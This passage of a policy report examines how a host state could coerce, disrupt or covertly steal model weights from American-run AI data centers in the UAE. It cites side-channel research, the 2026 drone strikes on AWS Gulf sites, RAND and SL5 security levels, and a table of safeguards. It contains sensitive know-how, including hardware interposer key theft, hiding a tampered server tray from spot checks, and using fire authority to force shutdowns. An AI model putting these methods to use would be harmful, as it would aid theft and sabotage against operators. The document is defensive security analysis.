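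The racks that go to Abu Dhabi may not offer the full protection. Washington measured G42's chip approval in Nvidia's GB300s, which come with Nvidia's own Arm-based processors instead of Intel's or AMD's. Their memory is soldered in place, so the three interposers would not fit. But the GPU's protection relies on a TEE in the main processor, and in September 2026 Sakurai could find no production hardware with Arm's version of one. An operator using those racks would depend almost entirely on locks, guards and careful control of administrator accounts.

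### What power draw and emissions reveal

A computer's power use and magnetic field also carry information about what it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a modern data center GPU. They recorded 930 five-second samples of training, inference and unrelated computing, using 17 open models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights. Their classifier told the three kinds of work apart with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

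Training was recognizable mainly by the moment when the system updates the model's weights. The researchers disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on a classifier built using examples of only the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99 percent of cases. The fourth mixed very small updates with ordinary inference, and the classifier detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a special rule raised that to at least 98 percent.

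Gargiulo and Kulp wanted to help inspectors verify agreements on AI, but a host could use the same signal to spy. The host would learn what kind of work the chip was doing, but not the model's weights or what users had written. The probe also has to be at the card, well inside the inner perimeter. Khazna's power equipment would normally reach only as far as the rack, where the signals from dozens of chips blend and the power supplies smooth out rapid changes.

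The utility sees even less detail. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows how the power used by individual servers adds up to the site-wide load that utilities use for planning. The chips in a large training run work in step, so their combined demand may rise and fall sharply enough to show at the substation. If so, the host's transmission company could probably tell when a developer's big training runs start and stop. A rival might pay for that information but would still be far from obtaining the model.

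Other measurements give clues about a model's design. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), researchers used a magnetic sensor near a GPU to work out the structure of a network running on it. *Energon* (2025) describes power patterns that differed with the size of the language model running on an Nvidia A40, an older data center GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite a 2026 study that aimed to identify a model's architecture through long-range electromagnetic snooping. An architecture has some commercial value, but it does not include the model's trained weights.

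Researchers have extracted model weights from much smaller devices. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are made for products such as smart cameras. They had to know the neural network's architecture, open the device and place a probe close to the chip. On the simpler board, the Jetson Nano, they recorded about 15 million measurements over 10 days, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). Recording measurements on the newer Orin Nano took one day. After another day or so of processing, they could extract a weight every five or six minutes.

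Recovering a trillion weights at five minutes each would take one computer about 9.5 million years. The work is easy to divide, but a million computers would still need almost a decade. These estimates assume a signal as clear as the one from the test boards, which have 128 and 1,024 processing cores. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has more than a million, all working at once and creating noise for each other. The methods will probably get faster, but they would have to improve enormously before electromagnetic measurements became a practical way to steal a frontier model. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

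### From the outer perimeter to the server

The researchers who attacked server memory and measured emissions could open their test machines, restart them and repeat an experiment for days. None of them tried to take a frontier model's weights from a guarded, American-staffed data hall. A host that controls only the outer perimeter would first have to get through the inner one, recruit someone who works inside it, or tamper with equipment on its way in.

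A break-in would be hard to hide from the operator. Fitting a memory interposer normally means switching off a server and opening it, probably in view of cameras. The host could use a fire alarm or a police inspection as cover, but the operator would know that outsiders had been in the room, and it could check or replace the servers they had reached.

A recruited technician would have an ordinary reason to open servers. The interposer would be most useful to the host if TEEs prevented even administrators from reading the weights. Without TEEs, an insider with an administrator's account might be able to copy the model directly, without special hardware. The 2025 attacks therefore weaken an extra layer of defense against insiders, who were already a risk.

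Tampering in transit suits a host better because its customs officers can hold any shipment. Inspectors can open a server and look inside, which they could not do with the precast columns at the Moscow embassy, but a large order is hard to check. The 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington approved for G42 would fill about 8,750 trays of four chips each. One tray has roughly enough memory for a model with a trillion weights, so the host might need to tamper with only one. If inspectors opened 300 trays at random, they would miss a single altered tray about 97 percent of the time.

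The device would still have to find the weights and get them out. TEE.fail recovered keys of a few dozen bytes each, not large amounts of data. A host that had recorded encrypted weights on the fiber might therefore try to steal the matching keys instead of a terabyte of data. The operator could make this much harder by using a new key for each transfer and erasing it afterward. No published experiment has combined a recording from the cable with a key taken from a server.

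## What the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers showed

Laboratory experiments leave out the host's air defenses, firefighters and regulators, but some of these were involved when American-run data centers were attacked during the 2026 war with Iran. On March 1 and 2, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. These were ordinary cloud sites, not AI campuses, but Amazon depended on its hosts to defend the buildings, put out the fires and allow a restart, as an AI company would.

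### Three data centers in about 18 hours

The war began on Saturday, February 28. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states with drones and missiles, according to The Stack. The best record of what followed at the data centers is the public status log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. AWS posted its first notice of trouble in the UAE at 4:51 p.m. local time on Sunday. Five hours later it said that "objects" had struck a data center at about 4:30 p.m., causing sparks and a fire.

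Amazon divides its UAE data centers into three availability zones, each with its own buildings and power, so that a fault in one leaves the others running. On the first night, customers who had spread their software across the zones stayed online, as intended. Just before 10 a.m. on Monday, Amazon reported trouble in Bahrain and, three minutes later, in a second UAE zone.

Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone but not two. After the second failure, customers in the UAE had trouble storing and retrieving files, could not start new virtual machines and lost access to much of the website they use to manage their accounts. The National (2026) reported that the damage impaired services that businesses, financial institutions and government entities relied on. Separate buildings protect well against a burst pipe or a failed transformer but much less well against a war,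 and they would do no better against a government that cut off all three zones at once.

Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

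### Six months of recovery notices

Amazon's estimates grew much longer as it learned how bad the damage was. The table follows the notices from AWS.

| Date of notice | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | One zone without power; recovery "multiple hours away" | No damage reported |
| March 2 | Two zones without power; at least a day | One zone without power; at least a day |
| April 30 | Unable to support customers reliably; several months | Whole region unavailable; several months |
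| September 15 | Data held only in the first zone is beyond recovery; work continues on the other two | Data held only in Bahrain is beyond recovery; next update in early 2027 |

The September notice lists the third Emirati zone as "affected", though it had kept running in March. Amazon did not explain what had happened to it. In mid-November, more than 120 services in the UAE still had the log's highest severity code. They included Bedrock, which customers use to access AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build their own.

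Amazon did much of the early repair work without touching the damaged buildings. Its engineers changed the storage software to run on the remaining equipment and routed traffic for the account website around the failed zones. By the evening of March 3, customers could store and retrieve new files. Retrieving many older files depended on repairing the buildings.

Most customers escaped by moving to other regions. Amazon urged them to restore their backups there, at first "ideally in Europe". Customers in Bahrain had at least four weeks to move because the second zone did not fail until April, and most had left by then. Customers who had kept the only copy of their data in Bahrain or in the first Emirati zone lost it. Amazon also suspended some billing in both regions, so it lost revenue as well as equipment.

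An AI developer that kept a copy of its weights abroad would lose less data than these customers did, but its computing power would be much harder to replace. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce capacity is, including for AI inference. Amazon could at least spread the cloud customers of two small countries across regions on three continents. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first two buildings at Stargate UAE implies about $6 billion of computing equipment, if such equipment makes up its usual 80 percent of the cost. Attack drones of the kind Iran builds typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

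### The fire department and the generators

According to Amazon's log, firefighters at the first Emirati site shut off power to the building and its generators. At 9:41 p.m., about five hours after the strike, AWS wrote that it was "still awaiting permission to turn the power back on".

A local authority cut off both grid and backup power without closing a road or opening a breaker at a substation. The firefighters had good reason, since spraying water around live electrical equipment can kill people. They made no demands, and nothing suggests that they kept the power off longer than necessary.

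But a host could use the same authority during a dispute. A fire inspector could report a fault in the battery room, order a shutdown and then take a week to approve the restart. The operator could challenge the order in court, but in most countries it would have to comply first. Neither diesel nor an on-site power plant would help. The host could also deny that the dispute was the reason more easily than if it cut power at the substation, because the order would come from a safety official with a plausible report.

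It is unclear how much the wait for permission affected Amazon's recovery. The company mentioned the wait only once, and in later notices it attributed the delay to repairs to the building, cooling and power systems as well as to "coordination with local authorities". Amazon was never able to restore the data in that zone, and earlier permission might have made no difference because the damage was so extensive.

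A fire also lets outsiders into the inner perimeter. Firefighters can't wait for a biometric check, and structural engineers, police and repair crews may follow them in while the cameras and door locks have no power. The log does not record who entered the data halls or what happened to the damaged drives. After a fire at an AI site, the operator would have to check or replace every surviving server.

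### Who could defend, repair and reopen the sites

A cloud company can reinforce a data center's roof, but in most countries it is not allowed to fire interceptors or jam a drone's radio signals. In the UAE, the armed forces mainly do that, and they operate American-made Patriot and THAAD missile batteries. American troops can help, as they did in January 2022, when American Patriot crews at Al Dhafra Air Base fired alongside Emirati ones during a Houthi missile attack on Abu Dhabi. The UAE Embassy also describes Talon Synapse, a joint task force in Abu Dhabi of American and Emirati specialists in AI, data and cybersecurity, whose work includes protecting critical infrastructure. It seems to be an intelligence and monitoring team, so it might help with warnings but would not shoot anything down.

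The damage to three sites in about 18 hours shows that the defenses there were not good enough, but not that the hosts gave data centers a low priority. A few drones will get through even a good defense if the attacker sends enough of them, and Amazon's log does not include how many the defenders stopped.

Still, when there are too few air-defense batteries to protect every site, the host decides which ones to defend, and data centers compete with airports, oil terminals, desalination plants and military bases. This gives the host a form of leverage that is unusually easy to disguise. In the middle of a war, it could move a battery from a data center to an oil terminal and give a sound military reason. The operator would bear the extra risk and could hardly prove that the move was a punishment.

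The host also depends on the United States for its Patriot and THAAD interceptors, and the United States reportedly threatened to withhold interceptors from Saudi Arabia in May 2026. A Gulf government that left an American campus exposed out of spite would risk its own resupply. How well an American company's servers in Abu Dhabi are protected therefore depends on the Emirati officers who decide where to place the batteries and the American officials who decide how many interceptors to send.

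Repairs need the host's cooperation at almost every step, from flights and road access to customs clearance for replacement servers. In September, AWS wrote that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE, and that it had notified "the relevant authorities" and was working with them. It did not name the authorities or list the approvals it needed.

The host can also influence whether customers can leave. Emirati rules generally require banks to keep their master records in the country, so a bank that followed Amazon's advice to move to Europe might have needed its regulator's consent. Amazon told customers to consider such requirements when choosing a new region. Refusing consent would keep customers dependent on a damaged site, but granting it quickly would make the site easier to do without and so weaken the host's leverage later.

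Governments at war often restrict news about damage as well. A 2021 Emirati law makes it a crime to spread rumors or false news that contradicts official announcements, with heavier penalties during a crisis. Amazon took nearly 36 hours after its first notice to attribute the damage to drones, and it declined to answer questions outside its status page, according to The Stack. W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* called Amazon's change in wording from "objects" to drone strikes a significant departure. On March 3 Amazon said it would send further updates directly to affected customers, and its public log has no new entry on either region from then until April 30.

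That pattern fits government pressure, but also a cautious legal department or a company that did not yet know what had hit it. Amazon eventually named the cause, while the war was still going on. Government pressure would matter in a dispute with the host because a government that can delay or shape the explanation for an outage has a better chance of hiding its own part in it. In the bargaining model, this lowers q. An operator like Amazon can publish from the United States, but its staff in the host country may still face the consequences.

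The hosts and Amazon wanted the same things during this episode. The UAE and Bahrain were under attack, their banks and agencies used the damaged services, and both had investors to reassure. Almost any theory would predict their cooperation, so it is very weak evidence of how either would treat an operator during a dispute. The permissions Amazon needed are more informative, because it would need much the same ones in a dispute.

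### Iran's threat to Stargate UAE

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was also a potential target. It included a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". A Reuters story in The Straits Times reports that two people confirmed the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which had not been public knowledge. The base hosts American troops and was a target during the war. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) adds that the map showed the campus next to the base. Neither account mentions an attack on the campus.

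Missile batteries that protect the base may also cover the campus, but a weapon aimed at the base could miss and hit a data hall. An enemy can also easily present the two as a single American target. The Revolutionary Guard had already used Amazon's work for the American military to justify attacking commercial data centers.

Iran could also offer to leave the campus alone if the UAE made the Americans drop a military customer. Such pressure can probably work on a Gulf government, since fear of Iranian retaliation seems to have led Saudi Arabia to restrict American forces in May. The UAE's known response to the video and the strikes, by contrast, was to begin redesigning the project.

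### The plan to disperse the campus

Emirati officials started reviewing their plans soon after the first Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times on September 11. Reuters spoke to six people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the single 10-square-mile campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the UAE. Officials were considering putting some of the centers underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and east.

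Three sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. The first phase would stay where it is, with some protection against air attack. If the first phase means all of Stargate UAE, up to 4 of the planned 5 gigawatts could be built elsewhere.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its specifics were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This does not contradict the sources, because work on the first buildings can stay on schedule while officials move the later ones, and G42 did not deny that they were doing so. OpenAI reported "good progress" on infrastructure but did not address the redesign. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond.

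The plan may still change. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final version or how it would affect costs and timing. Khazna is preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper, but it is unclear whether that phase will be built beside the first or elsewhere.

Several of the reported changes would also affect the balance between host and operator.

| Reported change | Effect in an attack by another country | Effect in a dispute with the host |
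|---|---|---|
| Several smaller sites | One strike stops less of the computing | The host can cut off one site and spare the rest; work spread across sites depends on local fiber |
| Separate mountain sites for sensitive data | Those sites are much harder to hit | If the host's own data is there, cutting off the other sites hurts it less |
| Underground halls | Rock and concrete absorb blasts | There are fewer ways in and out, and more hidden structure for the operator to inspect |
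| Interceptors and jammers | They can stop some drones and missiles | The host's soldiers may be close to the data halls; a jammer might disrupt the operator's satellite link |
| More backup power and cooling | The site can keep running after some damage | The site can also last longer if the host cuts the supply |

The second row may matter most. At a shared campus, a power cut would also hit Emirati agencies. Moving the government's most sensitive work to its own sites makes sense in a war with Iran, but it would also let the government switch off the American companies' other customers while keeping its own systems running. Nothing in the Reuters account suggests that officials intend this.

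Dispersal could also add parties on the host's side. Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have their own rulers, and a federal utility, not Abu Dhabi's, distributes their electricity. An American operator there would have to deal with another local government over land and permits, and another company over its grid connection. A split like the one between Belgium's regional and national interests would become more likely, although Abu Dhabi's money and control of the federal presidency would probably keep the other emirates aligned with it.

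### Who decides where the computing goes

According to Reuters, Emirati officials started the review and are choosing among the options. Executives learned about their thinking in briefings, and at least one American official knew about it. Reuters does not report any American company or agency approving a location. This fits the public agreements, which have G42 build the campus and do not mention an American right to choose or reject a site.

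The Americans have other ways to influence the decision. OpenAI could refuse to rent a hall it considered unsafe, and Washington could tighten the export rules for chips going to a location it disliked. Either would be a strong objection, because an underground hall is of little use without chips. The companies may well have raised concerns in private, and the plan to protect the first phase could partly reflect those concerns.

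Amazon's experience shows that an operator has more control over where its computing work runs than over the building. Amazon did not need a new site in the Gulf before telling its customers to leave, and most of them were running elsewhere long before anyone could repair the damage. It can also decide whether to return. In September it wrote that it remained committed to Bahrain "in the long term", but it gave no date for restoring service there. If the UAE puts the next phase somewhere OpenAI does not want, OpenAI can also send its work elsewhere, provided it can find the capacity.

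## Expert assessments and the safeguards they propose

Security specialists recommend several safeguards, including keeping the most valuable work elsewhere. Their recommendations rest mainly on judgment, because nobody has published a test of a host state attacking a guarded AI campus. Researchers instead ask people who have defended companies or worked in government what a determined attacker could do. Those people may know of incidents that never became public, but researchers have mostly asked them about foreign spies and criminals, and much less about a host government that controls both the land and the police.

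### RAND's five security levels

The term Security Level 5 comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 people about protecting model weights. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies and six were government information security specialists. The researchers listed 38 attack methods and asked how likely, on a scale from 1 to 5, each was to work for each of five grades of attacker. They circulated draft scores for comment, then held workshops where the experts could argue with each other. The final scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

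Each security level describes the protection a system needs against one grade of attacker, and each includes the measures of the levels before it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The cloud provider's ordinary data center security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
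| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | No personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters |

One of RAND's nine categories of attack is unauthorized physical access, which ranges from leaving an infected USB drive in a parking lot to walking in, breaking in armed, or taking over the site with military force. RAND considers a military takeover fairly easy for a state but expects severe consequences, since it would probably provoke retaliation. Its main example is Myanmar, where soldiers broke into data centers across the country on the day of the 2021 coup and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Those soldiers belonged to the host country's own army and had no border to cross or foreign air defenses to get past, so the usual consequences of a takeover hardly applied.

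A host also has easier options, such as getting into travelers' devices. RAND notes that states often do this at airports under the guise of a security inspection. On every trip, an American engineer who works in Abu Dhabi passes through an airport that the host controls.

A scale that ranks attackers by money and skill captures these advantages poorly. A small state with mediocre hackers may rank well below the top grade and still control the customs service, the police and the landlord. RAND acknowledges the problem in a single sentence. Its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting secretly, and it says companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home "will have a significantly harder time securing their weights", but it does not estimate how much harder.

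The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Their views also varied more on physical attacks, supply chains and recruited insiders than on ordinary hacking, so RAND's scores are least certain for the attacks that a host is best placed to carry out. The study covers only theft of weights, not power cuts or coercion.

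### What the SL5 draft requires

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that consulted about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data center landlords. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They concentrate on buildings and chips, which take years to prepare, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

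Every machine that can reach protected models has to stand inside a "Red Zone", a hardened space that follows Directive 705, the American rules for secure intelligence rooms. The main physical requirements are:

- **Building:** Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier without windows, except where safety codes require them. Pipes, ducts and cables may not leave gaps.
- **Perimeter:** People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. At least two fully vetted people must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked away.
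- **Power:** Dedicated equipment conditions the electricity so that nobody can read signals from the power line.
- **Emissions:** Radio shielding surrounds the zone. Racks that process protected models also need enclosures that weaken emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.
- **Cables:** Traffic from the machines that hold weights travels in hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves the zone, even if it is encrypted.

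The shielding would defeat most of the electromagnetic snooping that researchers have tried in laboratories. The power requirement would make it much harder for a host's utility to tell what kind of work the chips were doing, though the utility would still see roughly how much electricity the site used.

The draft also forbids any connection between the SL5 network and the outside world, apart from encrypted links to other SL5 sites. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The draft doesn't set the speed, but at 100 kilobits a second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take two and a half years. A public chatbot service would need a much faster connection. The first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE might send out 1.6 gigabits of text a second, and a thief who controlled that whole flow could remove a terabyte in under an hour and a half. RAND's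 experts had already argued heatedly over whether such limits work and how they affect legitimate use.

### Meeting SL5 in a building the host owns

Thiergart and colleagues do not discuss a site where the host state owns the shell and employs the guards. Some of their requirements could still be met at such a site. An operator could build a Red Zone as a sealed box inside Khazna's building, with its own walls, floor and ceiling, much as the Americans built secure floors on top of the bugged embassy in Moscow. The box would need large openings for power and for cooling to remove 200 megawatts of heat. The draft lists shared power, cooling and fire suppression among its unsolved problems, and at Stargate UAE the host's companies would probably run much of that equipment.

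Guarding is harder. The draft counts fences and outer gates as extra layers that help detect an intruder early, but they are worth much less if the guards report to the host, which may itself be the intruder. The operator would need its own response team close enough to reach the site of an alarm within five minutes, and the host would have to let that team in.

Vetting staff would also be difficult. The highest level of vetting includes interviews with the employee and their references. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help, even in the United States, and they have not settled how to screen foreign citizens. They would also let a company's own security chief certify its sites, though they ask whether self-certification means much. An operator has a reason to be lenient if it is paying for idle chips while it waits for a certificate.

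An operator might get close to SL5's protection against theft for a closed cluster that trains models or runs them only for internal research. A cluster that serves the public would fail the draft's network rules, whether it stood in Abu Dhabi or Texas. The operator could not guarantee that either cluster would keep running. The draft names availability as a goal but adds no requirements of its own for generators or stored fuel.

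### RAND's inference design and NIST's drafts

In August 2026 RAND took a more optimistic view of a narrower kind of site in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models. Each facility would divide its system into strictly separated parts and connect some of them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified) for the most important components.

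RAND considers these sites buildable today with proven technology. This is an engineering judgment rather than a test result, and RAND recommends detailed design and a prototype as the next step. The design gives up most connectivity, regular software changes and easy physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Restricting access would suit a site abroad, where local contractors might otherwise come and go, but a company that updates its models every few months would struggle with fixed software. RAND's stated aims are confidentiality and integrity, so an operator would still need a separate safeguard against power cuts.

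*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It finds that AI data centers are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states and that facilities outside the West will be "especially vulnerable". Its examples of likely attackers are China and Russia, not the host. It warns about tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation, and about theft through the separate networks administrators use to manage machines. It recommends building security in from the start because adding it later costs more and sometimes does not work.

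IAPS's first recommendation was a security standard written for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) supports the need for one. It compared widely used standards with the needs of frontier training sites and found that the standards were not designed for such sites. Few call for adequate control of electronic emissions outside classified settings. However, the comparison assumed a site with one owner and one tenant, so it does not address the risks of a landlord's control over the site.

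The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, published a draft analysis of AI data center security in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026) covers access, management, computing and storage. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Those are most of the layers that a host controls, so the draft offers little help with them.

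NIST has begun to discuss the missing parts. The program for its July workshop (NIST, 2026) includes talks on SL5, an SL3 standard from RAND, and a version of Directive 705 for AI data centers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the NIST draft as voluntary but notes that federal contracts have made earlier NIST guidance compulsory. The comment period for the draft closed on September 25.

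### The case for and against building in the Gulf

Most published warnings concern theft. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer in late 2024 that model weights would be "significantly harder to adequately secure" abroad. He and Konstantin Pilz were thinking of theft by a third country, especially China. Pilz added that a host with enough chips might not need to help China steal weights, because it could rent computing power to China or train models for it.

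*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes a more ordinary route, through shared buildings where short-term local contractors constantly swap servers and an American company's racks may stand inches from a Chinese tenant's. Shah is a former national security official at the Commerce Department. The Abu Dhabi campus should be safer in this respect, since the agreement reserves its computing capacity for American companies and approved cloud providers. But that rule covers only who rents the racks, so the contractors could still be local.

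Brookings has the broadest list of risks. Besides host leverage and physical attack, it includes local laws that could compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. A host could use such laws without sending anyone through the inner perimeter. Brookings asks which work can safely go to which countries, and on what conditions, but does not conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable. The paper sets out a research plan, informed by two private roundtables and funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centers abroad. It does not yet rank the risks.

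American officials have been the most prominent defenders of the Abu Dhabi project. Howard Lutnick stressed that Americans would operate it, and David Sacks stressed that inspectors could easily count the racks. Combined with older arguments for sharing chips conditionally, these points make a fairly strong case for the project, because the host could not read what ran on the machines and would depend on Washington for new machines.

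The best argument for Gulf sites is that Gulf states might otherwise build with China. Transformer reported the fear that blocking chip exports would push Arab states toward China and slow American companies that were short of power. If Abu Dhabi built a large campus with Chinese partners instead, Washington would have no American operator on the site and no licenses to withhold. The argument is weaker for the most sensitive models, because an American company could keep those at home and serve Gulf customers with others.

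American operation and chip licenses work well against chip diversion, and they discourage open coercion while both sides depend on each other. They do much less against covert access, because under a license Washington can penalize only the misconduct it discovers. The administrator accounts offer some protection, but an employee recruited as a spy might have one.

The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Shah and Feldman want the United States to support secure data center hubs abroad, and IAPS would attach security standards to exports. Nearly everyone would accept some foreign sites under some conditions. They disagree mainly about whether Americans could verify those conditions at a site that the host's companies build and guard. Neither side appears to have published an estimate of how much moving model weights abroad raises the risk of theft.

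### American rules on storing weights abroad

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting where companies could store the weights of advanced models. According to Shah and Feldman, the rule also specified safeguards for data centers holding those weights, such as keeping them on separate servers from other companies' data. On May 13, 2025, two days before the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Shah and Feldman call the rule "effectively dead", along with a 2024 proposal that would have made American cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI.

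No published federal rule appears to have replaced the storage requirements. The remaining controls mostly apply to the chips. The unlisted security conditions on G42's export approval may well cover model weights, but the July 2026 exemption gives Washington fewer opportunities to add conditions.

A 2026 executive order covers the release of new models, not where companies keep them. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that developers may offer certain models to the government for a security review of up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. According to the Wiley alert, members of Congress have proposed restrictions and oversight for data centers, but these proposals are not binding.

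Chip approvals may be the most practical way to restore a storage rule. IAPS suggests that governments could use a data center security standard to set export requirements. If NIST finishes the parts on buildings and staff, the Commerce Department could make them a condition of future chip approvals without waiting for Congress. The department would have to close the gap for exempt buyers separately.

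### Nine safeguards compared

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence about each layer of the site, assuming the host is the attacker.

| Safeguard | Coercion | Disruption | Covert access | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-guarded inner perimeter | Little help | Little help | Strong against intruders | The host must admit the guards, and its police can still enter |
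| Tamper evidence | Little help | Helps show who was responsible | Strong for detection | Someone must be able to trust and receive the records |
| Inspected deliveries | No help | Some help against sabotaged parts | Strong for new equipment | Delay |
| Weights erased on alarm | Makes seizure less rewarding | Can make it worse | Strong if the alarm works | False alarms |
| Keys held in the US | Little help | Can make it worse | Moderate | The key has to reach the site eventually |
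| No frontier weights on site | Some help | No help | Nearly complete for those weights | Lost business |
| Spare capacity elsewhere | Strong | Strong | No help; adds copies to protect | Up to $29 million a week |
| Supplies on site | Some help | Strong for a few days | No help | About $210 million for generators |
| Treaty protection and arbitration | Some help | Some help | Little help | Slow, and weakest when relations are worst |

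Ten guard posts staffed around the clock need about 50 people. At an assumed $250,000 per guard, they would cost $12.5 million a year, a small sum for a site with $7.6 billion of buildings and equipment. Getting the host's consent would be harder than paying for the guards. Guards can stop a contractor with a false work order, but they could not lawfully resist a police search.

Records would at least show that a search had taken place. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking chip attestations to tamper-evident cameras and access logs that outsiders can check. In the bargaining model, this raises the chance that others learn what the host did. The scheme depends partly on attestation keys, which TEE.fail showed an attacker can steal from some processors. It also needs a connection, so the operator should treat a sudden loss of contact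 as an alarm.

Spot checks of deliveries would probably miss a single altered tray among the 8,750 in G42's approved chip order. Checking every tray could be practical. At two hours each, the work would take 17,500 hours, or about 22 weeks for a team of 20. The inspectors would still have to recognize a device disguised as a normal component, and the SL5 draft suggests using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests to do so. Shipping the trays in sealed containers under constant American escort could avoid much of this work if the host's customs officers agreed not to open them.

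An operator can make encrypted weights useless almost instantly by erasing the key, and the SL5 draft allows for this kind of response to tampering. A power cut also helps because ordinary memory soon loses its contents, although RAND notes that attackers can slow the loss by freezing the chips. A false alarm need not cause a long outage if the operator has another copy. Reloading a one-terabyte model at 100 gigabits a second takes 80 seconds, plus the time needed to check that the site is safe. But the host could set off the alarm repeatedly and blame a faulty sensor.

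Releasing decryption keys only after attestation, as Nvidia describes, makes a stolen drive unreadable. But if a site needs a key from abroad to restart, the host can disrupt it more easily by cutting the power briefly and then blocking the fiber so the key can't arrive. Keys are so small that any satellite link could carry them, so a licensed backup link is worth far more than it costs. Neither measure protects model weights from an insider who can reach them while the machines are running.

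An operator could prevent the theft of its newest models' weights from a Gulf site by keeping them in the United States and serving the Gulf with older models or with open-weight models, which anyone can already download. Customers' data would still need protection. If older models earned a quarter less, the full gigawatt would bring in about $115 million less revenue a week, based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate for sites with Nvidia chips. That loss could shrink, because a model that is too sensitive to send abroad this year may no longer be next year.

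Keeping frontier weights out of the site would also make it harder for the host to coerce Washington and the operator, because they would have less at stake there. This fits Brookings' question about which work belongs where, and it needs no permission from the host. But it would frustrate a host that expected the best models in return for its money and electricity. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify a promise to keep the weights out unless the operator let them check.

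Spare capacity is the best protection against coercion because it reduces what the operator loses by refusing a demand. Keeping an idle copy of the first 200 megawatts would cost about $29 million a week. Five sites of that size could share one reserve for about $6 million a week each, as long as they did not fail at the same time. The operator could also run interruptible research on the reserve. Every extra site that holds the same model gives thieves another target, so this safeguard works best with good security at home.

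Generators for 260 megawatts would cost roughly $210 million at an assumed $800 per kilowatt, or just under 3 percent of the capital cost of the first two buildings. Tanks and fuel would cost extra. The generators would protect against a short power cut and give the operator time to move work elsewhere, but they are a poor substitute for spare capacity if the host is willing to prolong the cut.

**Treaties and arbitration.** The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE, so an American company would depend mainly on its contracts unless it invested through a country that has one. Arbitrators can award compensation, but they often take years, which is too slow to help a tenant whose electricity has been cut off. An award could still matter after an open seizure, especially if the host's companies had assets abroad that courts could reach. After a covert theft, the company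 might never learn it had a claim.

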